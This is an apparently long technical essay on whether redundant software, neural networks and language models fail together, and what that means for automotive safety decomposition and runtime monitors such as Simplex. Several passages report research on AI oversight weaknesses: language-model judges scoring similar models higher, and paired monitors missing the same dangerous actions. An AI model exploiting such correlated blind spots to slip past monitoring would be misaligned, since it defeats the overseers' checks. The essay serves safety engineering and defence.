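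Littlewood and colleagues tested that expectation on existing data. They imitated a better development process by removing the least reliable programs from the 1986 set, and a worse process by removing the most reliable. The benefit of voting tended to grow with reliability, though unevenly, from a factor of about 8 to more than 50. In the NASA data, where they compared six operating conditions, the trend was the opposite. Voting made failures 64 times rarer in a condition where single programs often failed, but only about twice as rare in the condition where they were most reliable. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflicting trends make it unsafe to assume a particular benefit for a new project.

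In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) paired each Virginia program with each California program and counted a failure only when both failed. On average, the pairs failed 64 times less often than single programs, but 30 times more often than independence predicted. The two ratios lead to different forecasts for more reliable programs. If each program became 100 times more reliable, the joint failure probability would be about 10⁻⁷ with the first ratio held constant, or 10⁻⁹ with the second held constant. The experiment doesn't show which ratio, if either, would stay the same.

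In the agents' experiment, money might have been better spent on ordinary testing than on voting. The circle error affects 419 inputs in a million, so 200 acceptance tests had about an 8% chance of exposing it. About 11,000 random tests would have exposed it with 99% probability. Since 27 programs never failed, a team with a reliable source of correct answers could have tested several programs and kept one of those 27.

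Hatton is still right that redundancy can be worth its cost even when failures are correlated. Voting reduced the average failure rate in both versions of the launch interceptor experiment. Nothing in ISO 26262 prevents a manufacturer from developing each element at ASIL D and adding diversity as further protection. Popov and colleagues note that the 2011 edition of the standard highly recommends "diverse design" for detecting errors in ASIL D software.

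### Why a lower failure rate does not justify a lower ASIL

Decomposition requires each element to satisfy the safety requirement when the other fails, so a benefit on average is not enough. If both elements contain the circle error, neither satisfies the requirement on the 419 inputs, and both keep the initial ASIL. This is true for the group of programs in the car even though voting reduces failures by a factor of three across all possible groups.

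Reduced rigour may also make the shared errors more common. Suppose a team reviews and tests each program less thoroughly because it plans to use three. If errors such as the circle error become three times as frequent as a result, the threefold benefit seen in the agents' experiment disappears. Hatton's argument is about whether such a trade is worthwhile on average, but an assessor has to decide whether these particular elements are independent enough for it to be safe.

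A test with no joint failures would not prove independence either. Suppose two programs each fail on 100 of a million inputs, but never on the same one. If their failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be 1 in 100 million, but the test shows with 95% confidence only that it is below about 3 in a million, a bound 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A test can therefore refute a claim of independence after relatively few joint failures, but a test without any can support the claim only alongside the dependent failure analysis.

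## Testing whether neural networks and language models fail together

Engineers can read and correct a program written by a coding agent, but the redundant element in a car would usually be the trained network itself, whose errors show up only when someone runs it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports an early test of whether such networks fail independently. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the results are still useful because the researchers changed one factor at a time.

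### Changing the data, the architecture and the starting weights

The networks had to recognise handwritten letters from EMNIST, a set of small grey images, or objects in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The two networks in a pair could differ in their training images, their architecture (one had an extra layer) and the rule for drawing their random starting weights. Gottschalk and colleagues tried all eight combinations ten times each, and four of the combinations show the pattern.

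| What differed within the pair | φ, letters | Average accuracy, letters | φ, photographs | Average accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture and starting weights | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training images only | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture and starting weights made no noticeable difference to φ. Almost all of the fall in φ came from using different training images, and even the most different pairs were far from independent. The different images were two separate parts of one collection, with the same source and labelling rules. Datasets collected by separate teams might have lowered φ further.

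The lower φ did not make joint failures rarer, because the networks trained on different images were also less accurate. If both networks in a pair fail equally often, the joint-failure formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5% on letters for both the most similar and the most different pairs. On photographs, the rate rises from 22% for the most similar pairs to 26% for the most different, even though their φ is lower.

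Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. For the pairs that differed in all three ways, φ was 0.27 on the most uncertain eighth of the letters and 0.98 or higher on the half where the networks were most confident. Confident networks are seldom wrong on such a simple task, so the high values probably rest on few failures. But confident errors that both networks make are the most dangerous kind, because neither comparing the networks' outputs nor checking their confidence would reveal them.

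### Training for independence

The researchers then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. When one network gave a wrong answer, the other received a penalty that grew with the probability it assigned to that answer. A weight, λ, set how much this penalty counted relative to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

With two networks and λ = 7.5, φ fell to about 0.5. The accuracy of their combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%, although each network alone became slightly less accurate. At λ = 200, φ fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%.

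The trade-off was clearer with five networks on the letters.

| λ | Average φ | Accuracy of single networks | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |

If the five networks had failed independently at their normal accuracy of 92%, at least one would have been right on almost every letter, and at least three on more than 99% of letters. Training for independence slightly raised the share of letters that at least one network got right, but lowered the share that at least three got right. At λ = 100, one network got most letters wrong, which lowers φ but would not help in a car. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made φ negative but improved the group less.

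A team that trains components to fail independently should report the joint failure rate and each component's own failure rate before and after that training, because a lower φ by itself may only mean that one component has become worse.

### Different views and different sensors

Giving each network a different input worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and showed each of five networks the same digit from a different angle. The average φ was about 0.25 without any special training. Each network was right on 70% to 81% of the digits, and at least one network was right on 97% of them.

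All five therefore failed together on about 3% of the digits, whereas multiplying their failure rates predicts about 0.1%. The relative gap would be much larger for highly reliable components. If two detectors each fail once in 10,000 inputs, a φ of 0.25 makes joint failure about 2,500 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently.

Five views of one digital object are much less diverse than a camera, a lidar and a radar, which respond to different physical properties. A year earlier, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) had recommended using a camera subsystem and a separate radar and lidar subsystem, instead of one channel that combines all three and suffers when any of them is dirty or gives misleading readings. The design is sensible, but the argument for its reliability assumes that the two subsystems fail independently.

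According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that assumption holds reasonably well for some problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but leaves a radar's distance measurements intact. It can fail when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can also shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy. Both kinds of fault are good candidates for a dependent failure analysis, but the paper only classifies faults and gives no failure correlation.

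Published measurements of φ between real camera, lidar and radar networks are hard to find, so for now an engineer has to test the actual pair of networks. The result will depend on the test conditions, since heavy snow may affect all three sensors while darkness affects mainly the camera.

### Why a low correlation is so hard to prove

Suppose two detectors must not both fail on more than 1 in 100 million inputs. If engineers test the pair as a single system, they need about 300 million inputs without a joint failure to show this with 95% confidence. If the detectors fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only 1 in 10,000, which engineers can show by testing each detector on about 37,000 inputs without a failure.

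The saving is real only if φ is no larger than about 0.0001, the failure rate of a single detector. Engineers have to prove this too, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many inputs that takes. Even if the true φ is exactly 0, an estimate from N inputs has a standard error of about 1/√N. To be 95% confident that φ is below a limit L, engineers need 1.645/√N to be no more than L, which gives

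N ≈ 2.7 / L²

With L = 0.0001, the target for the pair is 10⁻⁸ and N is about 270 million. L is the square root of the target, so N is always about 2.7 divided by the target. Testing the whole system directly takes about 3 divided by the target. Proving that the detectors are independent enough therefore takes about as many tests as proving the whole system safe.

Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the estimate of φ is normally distributed. If the detectors are independent, only about three joint failures will occur in 270 million inputs, and a difference of one or two would change the estimate considerably.

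Tolerating a higher φ and demanding better detectors does not reduce the number of test inputs needed. Suppose detector A fails once in a million inputs and detector B may fail on at most 1% of the inputs on which A fails. To show with 95% confidence that B meets this limit, engineers need about 300 inputs on which A fails, and B must handle all of them correctly. At one failure per million inputs, collecting them again takes about 300 million inputs.

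They could look for A's failures in a simulator, where inputs are easy to generate and the correct answers are known in advance. Gottschalk and colleagues mention synthetic data as one possible solution, but warn that simulated images differ from real ones. If the simulator leaves out a condition that defeats both detectors, the test will underestimate how much their failures overlap.

They estimate that direct evidence that a perception system is much safer than a human driver in road traffic would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Using two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million images, but with a correlation of φ = 0.01 the requirement would rise to about 37 billion. With the correlations they measured, using two systems would cut the original figure by a factor of ten at most.

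These estimates are rough, and the researchers assumed several of the safety factors in them. But the scaling argument does not depend on those assumptions, so a measured φ cannot replace the dependent failure analysis for very reliable components.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Large language models are easier to compare than driving networks because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and its own task, in which models rated how well job applicants suited a position.

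For the leaderboards, the researchers looked at the questions that both models in each pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The job task had no single correct answer, so they subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

| Data | Models | Items | Result | If errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer in 42% of cases | 13% |
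| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases | 33% |
| Applicants and jobs | 20 | 1,800 pairs | Correlation of about 0.65 for average models from different companies | 0 |

Some of the similarity reflects common origins. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they shared an architecture. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If an assessor can't inspect a supplier's training data, agreement this high is a reason to ask whether two products contain the same base model.

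More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. According to the regression, this rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. Replacing two redundant components with more accurate ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

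The explanation might be that accurate models fail mainly on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate models agree because they are right. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions in a test of more than 12,000 on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

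Such cases were too rare to explain the overall pattern. Bradley compared all pairs of the 37 models, allowing for the number of options in each question, and every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. The median pair was 13 standard deviations above the random rate. As with the z-test for programs, this figure shows that the agreement isn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is.

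### Adjusting agreement for chance

Raw agreement can make two models look more dependent than they are. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong and choose at random will agree a third of the time. With ten options, they will agree a ninth of the time. This accounts for much of the difference between Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, where raw agreement was 42% for Hugging Face and 60% for Helm. The excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess, is about 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for Helm.

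Accuracy also inflates agreement if we count all the questions. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for both effects. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

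Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 85% of the questions. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. It is 0 for independent models and negative for models that agree less often than chance predicts.

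The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to all the options. If one model gives an option 99% and another gives it 51%, both choose the same answer, but CAPA does not count this as full agreement. Earlier measures, including φ, depend only on whether each answer is right, so two different wrong answers count as the same failure.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their tests. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Models with an alternative to the usual transformer architecture were not clearly more diverse, which fits the result for the small image networks.

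Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by the researchers' measure. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 for individual judges after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A monitor from a different company can therefore also overrate the model it checks if their answers are similar enough. The researchers caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

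The right correction for chance agreement depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates chance agreement from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This removes the effect of wrong answers that many models choose, which helps identify pairs of models that are unusually alike. A safety claim should not subtract that effect, because if two redundant detectors both miss a pedestrian, the danger is the same whether or not a third would also have failed.

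### Using one model twice

Running a language model a second time may not correct its first answer, even though its outputs are randomly sampled. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options and leaving out the passages the questions referred to. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so asking again would almost never have helped.

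Retraining a model with a different random seed also adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges trained from the same Qwen base model by the same method, with only the seed changed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same set. The second judge added only about a tenth of what an independent judge would have added.

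*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the effect in AI agents doing office tasks, such as applying a refund policy, checking a payment against a limit and comparing customers with a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results against fixed rules, without using a language model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before the main experiment, in which agent A passed its work to agent B.

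Agent A always used Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. For agent B, the researchers used the same model, a smaller one from Mistral or one from Google. They ran 6,000 tasks for each combination. The rows for independence and for B's failures given A's are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| | Same model | Different model, same company | Different company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
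| B fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| φ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| B fails when A has failed | 92% | 97% | 87% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

Two copies of one model had a φ of 0.92, and when the first copy failed, the second succeeded only 8% of the time.

The smaller Mistral model succeeded in only 3% of the cases in which A failed, fewer than either alternative, although its lower φ would suggest that it is the best partner. Its φ is lower because it fails much more often than A. With these failure rates, φ cannot exceed about 0.79, so 0.75 indicates an almost complete overlap.

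The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that B fails when A has failed by the odds that B fails when A has succeeded, so it equals 1 if their failures are independent. By this measure, using a different model clearly reduced the dependence. Choosing a different company as well made no further difference distinguishable from chance. This supports Ghanem's warning that vendor labels are weak evidence of independence.

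Some of the dependence in the table may be a cascade, since B worked from A's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested designs in which the agents received the task separately and never saw each other's work. Failures were still strongly correlated, and again more so between copies of one model. Across all the designs, φ ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. The researchers left one pair of agents unchanged throughout, and its results did not differ between versions of the experiment. This is good evidence that the substitutions caused the changes.

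The experiment is a limited guide to safety components. The models were small and failed on more than a third of tasks. The tasks also came from only six generators, so a single kind of task that every model found hard could have produced much of the correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee described. The models would still have failed together, but a different mix of tasks would give a different φ.

Like language models, classical machine-learning methods can fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which McDonnell and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on detecting network intrusions and predicting hospital readmissions. Although the methods work in quite different ways, φ was 0.61, and joint errors were 3.5 times as frequent as they would be if the methods failed independently.

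### When fifteen models vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from at least 11 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. But if the models had failed independently with their individual accuracies, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The vote fell short of that because the models' errors overlapped. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal quality also hurt the vote, because weak models that shared an error could outvote strong ones. Nogueira and colleagues found the same for generated code, where no group of models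 beat the best single one.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried to identify it with several "routers", programs that choose which model should answer a question. On a mixed set of questions, the best router achieved 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

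A safety system may not need to identify which model is right. If any of several detectors can trigger the brakes, one correct detection is enough, so the 98.4% is closer to the relevant figure than the 84.3%. But each added detector also brings more false alarms, and braking without a reason on a motorway is itself dangerous.

For that kind of system, the important number is how often all the components fail together. Chen measured this for 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%, and a more detailed version using each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 joint failures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, the result is an example of how checking components only in pairs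 can understate how often the whole group fails.

In a smaller set of 15 recent models, the average φ was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy questions and 0.38 on harder ones. Models from the same developer had only slightly higher values than others (0.53 against 0.46, and 0.40 against 0.38). These values are probably better estimates for current language models than those from older leaderboards, although they also come from question answering.

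### From exam questions to safety tasks

How often two components fail together is different from how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent. Then 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the monitors give the same wrong explanation whenever both miss, their agreement when both are wrong is 100%, but the joint miss rate is still the 1% that a designer who assumed independence would expect.

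Suppose both monitors miss the same 10% of dangerous actions, but one mistakes each of these actions for maintenance and the other mistakes it for a test. They never agree on a wrong answer, yet the second monitor adds no protection. For monitors that can only allow or block an action, measuring how often they agree when both are wrong is useless. There is only one way to be wrong about a dangerous action, so the result is always 100%.

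The multiple-choice format can also hide joint failures. A model that can't solve a four-option question may still pick the right answer by chance, and among dozens of models at least one usually does. When Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, every model failed on 12.7% of them. The multiple-choice version had largely hidden this kind of joint failure. A planner that must produce a path, or a monitor that must detect an unlisted danger, is closer to the version without options.

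Tests with numerical answers also show correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, they will be off by the same amount whatever happens, even if neither has made a mistake.

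Rough estimates of known quantities avoid that problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made such estimates, and two models' average errors on a question correlated at 0.83. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.69 after corrections for extreme quantities and their general trend. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family. In two of the tests, averaging all 15 models' answers left the shared error almost unchanged, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

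These correlations may not hold for a pair of components in a car. The tested models got from a tenth to more than half of the questions wrong, while a safety requirement may allow at most one failure in 10,000 inputs. Joint failures at that rate come from rare conditions that an exam may not include. Still, the results make it unreasonable to assume independence without testing it, and they suggest that using different suppliers, architectures or random seeds is not enough to establish it.

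A more relevant test would run both components on the same dangerous inputs, drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers would then count how often both components succeed, only A fails, only B fails, and both fail. From these counts they could calculate every measure used here, including the share of A's failures in which B also fails, which φ can hide.

Engineers also need to check the scoring, because both components share it in the test. An early version of Chen's scoring program looked only for the first letter of an answer and misjudged models that wrote at length, in one case by 26 percentage points of accuracy. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option with two contradictory figures. Such errors can create spurious joint failures, and a wrong label that matches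 both components' mistake can hide a real one. Before using a measured correlation in a safety argument, engineers should therefore examine the inputs on which both components supposedly failed and a sample of those on which both supposedly succeeded.

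## Choosing redundant components that fail differently

Two AI components of the same general kind tend to fail together, so redundancy requires a second component that shares fewer causes of failure with the first. The table ranks the options by how many shared causes they remove, from fewest to most.

| Second component | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
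| Same model, another prompt | A badly worded instruction | Everything in the weights | Almost none |
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | Errors from one fine-tuning run | The base model and its pretraining data | One more training run |
| Another base model | Errors and tampering specific to one set of weights | Overlapping public data, labelling rules, specification | A second supplier, perhaps a weaker model |
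| A model with separate training data | Wrong labels and gaps in one dataset | Inputs, training objective, specification | A second round of collecting and labelling |
| A model with another sensor | Dirt, glare and faults in one sensor | Labelling rules, specification, weather that affects both sensors | Hardware, calibration and a new dataset |
| A checker that nobody trained | Errors that come from training | The specification and any shared inputs | Somebody has to write down the complete requirement |

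The measurements in the previous two sections support this order only roughly, because they come from different tasks. Changing the prompt made little difference, but changing the base model or using different views of an object clearly reduced the dependence. The options also overlap. A lidar network, for example, needs its own training data, so using a different type of sensor usually removes two shared causes of failure.

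The ranking does not replace the dependent failure analysis. If the analysis finds that the specification leaves out people lying in the road, adding a second camera will not help, and correcting the specification is far cheaper.

The last row covers several kinds of checker. A rule-based checker compares an output with conditions that an engineer wrote. Static analysis examines program code without running it and finds certain kinds of fault, such as a write beyond the end of a block of memory. A formal proof shows that a program meets a mathematical specification for every input. A physical limit, such as a motor too weak to exceed a certain speed, applies regardless of what the software computes. None of these can inherit an error from training data or a base model, but all except the physical limit can work perfectly and still enforce a requirement that is wrong.

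### Giving the full requirement to a simple checker

The combination D(D) + QM(D) lets a simple checker meet the whole requirement, while the AI component needs only ordinary quality processes. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a monitor that watches a learned component's output, or the feedback from whatever the component controls. When the monitor detects a dangerous situation, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value chosen in advance. As with any split, the monitor and the component must be sufficiently independent.

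*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) presents such a monitor for the path planner of an autonomous racing car. The monitor, called the "Supervisor" and intended for ASIL D, checks every path before it reaches the car's controller. At every time step, the planner delivers a driving path and an emergency path that ends at a standstill. If the Supervisor rejects either, the car follows the previous emergency path, which has already passed its checks.

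One of its checks, which Stahl and colleagues take from earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, shows how short a checker's specification can be. The gap d to the car in front is safe if

d > v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r and the front car at b_f. If both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the gap must exceed 22 metres. Engineers can verify code for this formula by conventional methods, and retraining the planner does not change it.

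The Supervisor gave acceptable verdicts in 32 simulated critical scenarios and raised no alarm on recorded drives of a real car. The test was lenient because Stahl and colleagues counted either verdict as correct during fairly long intervals.

The checker needs the full ASIL for this arrangement to work. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B, and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. Under the standard's permitted combinations, if the monitor is at B(D), the AI component must also meet B(D). The safe-state mechanism does not compensate for the monitor's lower ASIL, because it acts only if the monitor detects the failure.

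The checker must also be able to intervene in every failure mode of the AI component. Otherwise, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains, the component keeps some of the safety requirements. In its example, a neural network estimates a battery's charge, and a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature can block the estimate before the battery dangerously overheats. The safety requirements for estimates that drift, oscillate or freeze at a plausible value fall partly on the network, so engineers still need evidence about the network itself.

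Even a justified QM rating covers only malfunctions. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if a perception network wrongly accepts a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. Their ISO 21448 analysis found that this could cause severe injuries even though nothing had malfunctioned. There is even more reason to examine the performance of a network rated QM(D), because it contributes to an ASIL D hazard rather than a QM hazard as in this example.

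### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, combines a checker with a verified fallback. It works in four steps:

1. A capable but unverified component proposes an action.
2. A simple, verified component checks the action against safety constraints.
3. If the action passes, the system carries it out.
4. If it fails, the simple component substitutes its own safe action.

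The check has to reject an action early enough for the fallback to work. A rule that lets a car keep approaching a wall until the two touch would be easy to verify but useless, because the fallback would start too late to prevent the collision.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a version of Simplex for obstacle detection. The safety layer in Perception Simplex groups lidar points by their geometry, without machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect a one-metre obstacle up to 80 metres away. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within this distance. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical, the safety layer brakes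 the car to a standstill.

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex reduces this unnecessary braking with two links between the layers. Through the first, the safety layer sends the planner the constraint its action violates and requests another action. The car uses the new action if it passes the safety layer's check and stops otherwise. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every action still has to pass the check.

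The second link is riskier because it gives the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when only the obstacle detector fails. They assume working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles, although the guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car.

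Their proof requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be "independent", meaning only that neither uses the other's output. Under ISO 26262, independence also requires that the two have no common-cause failures. In their test system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so a single flaw could corrupt both. The network might miss an obstacle in the car's own lane and also shift the lane boundary, so the safety layer places the obstacle in the next lane. The car would then only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake.

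Their formulas show this effect. Suppose both detectors are faulty, and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link that leads from it. The probability of an unsafe result is then 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues place this case outside the guarantees of both designs, but it matters most for an ASIL decomposition. Like the speed sensor in the motor example, the lane detector would need the ASIL of the safety mechanism that relies on it.

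The researchers tested the second link in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and scenario. To imitate the network missing an obstacle, they replayed its driving from a run with no obstacle.

| | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

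In a separate simulator, the first link let the car replan around a missed obstacle in its lane and finish 29 of 39 runs. Both links therefore made the car more useful. The main tests took place in clear daylight without traffic, and the researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the results don't measure how often the two detectors fail together.

### When a better controller makes the monitor worse

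A checker with its own sensor and no learned parts can still depend on the component it checks. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which processed lidar data conventionally to trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and they then repeated the runs to see which crashes the monitor could prevent.

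In ordinary traffic, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% with the first version to 57% with the last. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could handle. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the last version was safer than the second by itself but more dangerous with the monitor:

| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
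| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If an engineer had measured the monitor with the second version and assumed it would perform the same with the last, they would have underestimated the last version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels. Similarly, Littlewood warned that β can rise as components improve.

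The car was far too unsafe for these rates to apply to real vehicles, and Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can occur. That possibility is enough to rule out reusing a measurement made before retraining. The problem disappears only when the checker handles every failure that could violate the requirement, because then training cannot leave a set of failures that is harder for the checker to handle.

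### Where no short specification exists

Engineers can assign the full requirement to a checker only if they can specify that requirement completely. Salay and Czarnecki suggest making the requirement stricter until engineers can do so. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but detecting that something is in the way may be enough to avoid collisions, and conventional code can do that. The drawback is that the car also brakes for a harmless cardboard box.

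This does not work where the category matters. For instance, a pedestrian, unlike a lamp post, may step into the road. Engineers who defined a pedestrian as a connected head, torso, two arms and two legs would still have to define a head or an arm in terms of pixels, which is no easier. The definition would also miss a person whose legs are hidden behind a car.

A partial rule is still useful. Salay and Czarnecki describe a fallback that, when the network is unsure, treats every object under eight feet (2.4 metres) tall as a pedestrian. However, the fallback does nothing when the network is confident but wrong, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that these were the errors two networks were most likely to share.

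The racing car's Supervisor has a similar gap. Stahl and colleagues derived six conditions for a safe path by going through every interface between the car and its surroundings. The first, that the car perceives all objects correctly, is an assumption the Supervisor cannot check. They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a complete list. A monitor that checked only for collisions, for example, would approve a path that exceeds the tyres' grip.

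For a language model that writes software or answers questions, the gap is wider. No short formula can decide whether a program does what the customer wanted or whether a summary is fair. Conventional checkers can still enforce parts of the requirement, for example that the code is free of a certain class of error, or that an agent writes only to one folder. Teams often give the rest to a second model, which brings back the shared causes of failure that a conventional checker avoids.

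### The human reviewer as a redundant element

When no program can check the whole requirement, a person often checks it. Human reviewers do not share the model's weights and may have information the model lacks. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that judges can consider facts missing from an algorithm's inputs but are inconsistent from case to case. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that the errors of several human reviewers partly cancel, whereas those of AI reviewers are correlated. But it also cites experiments at a machine-learning conference in which other reviewers would have decided differently on about half of the accepted papers. Some of the independence between people is therefore noise, which makes their errors less correlated but doesn't make them less frequent.

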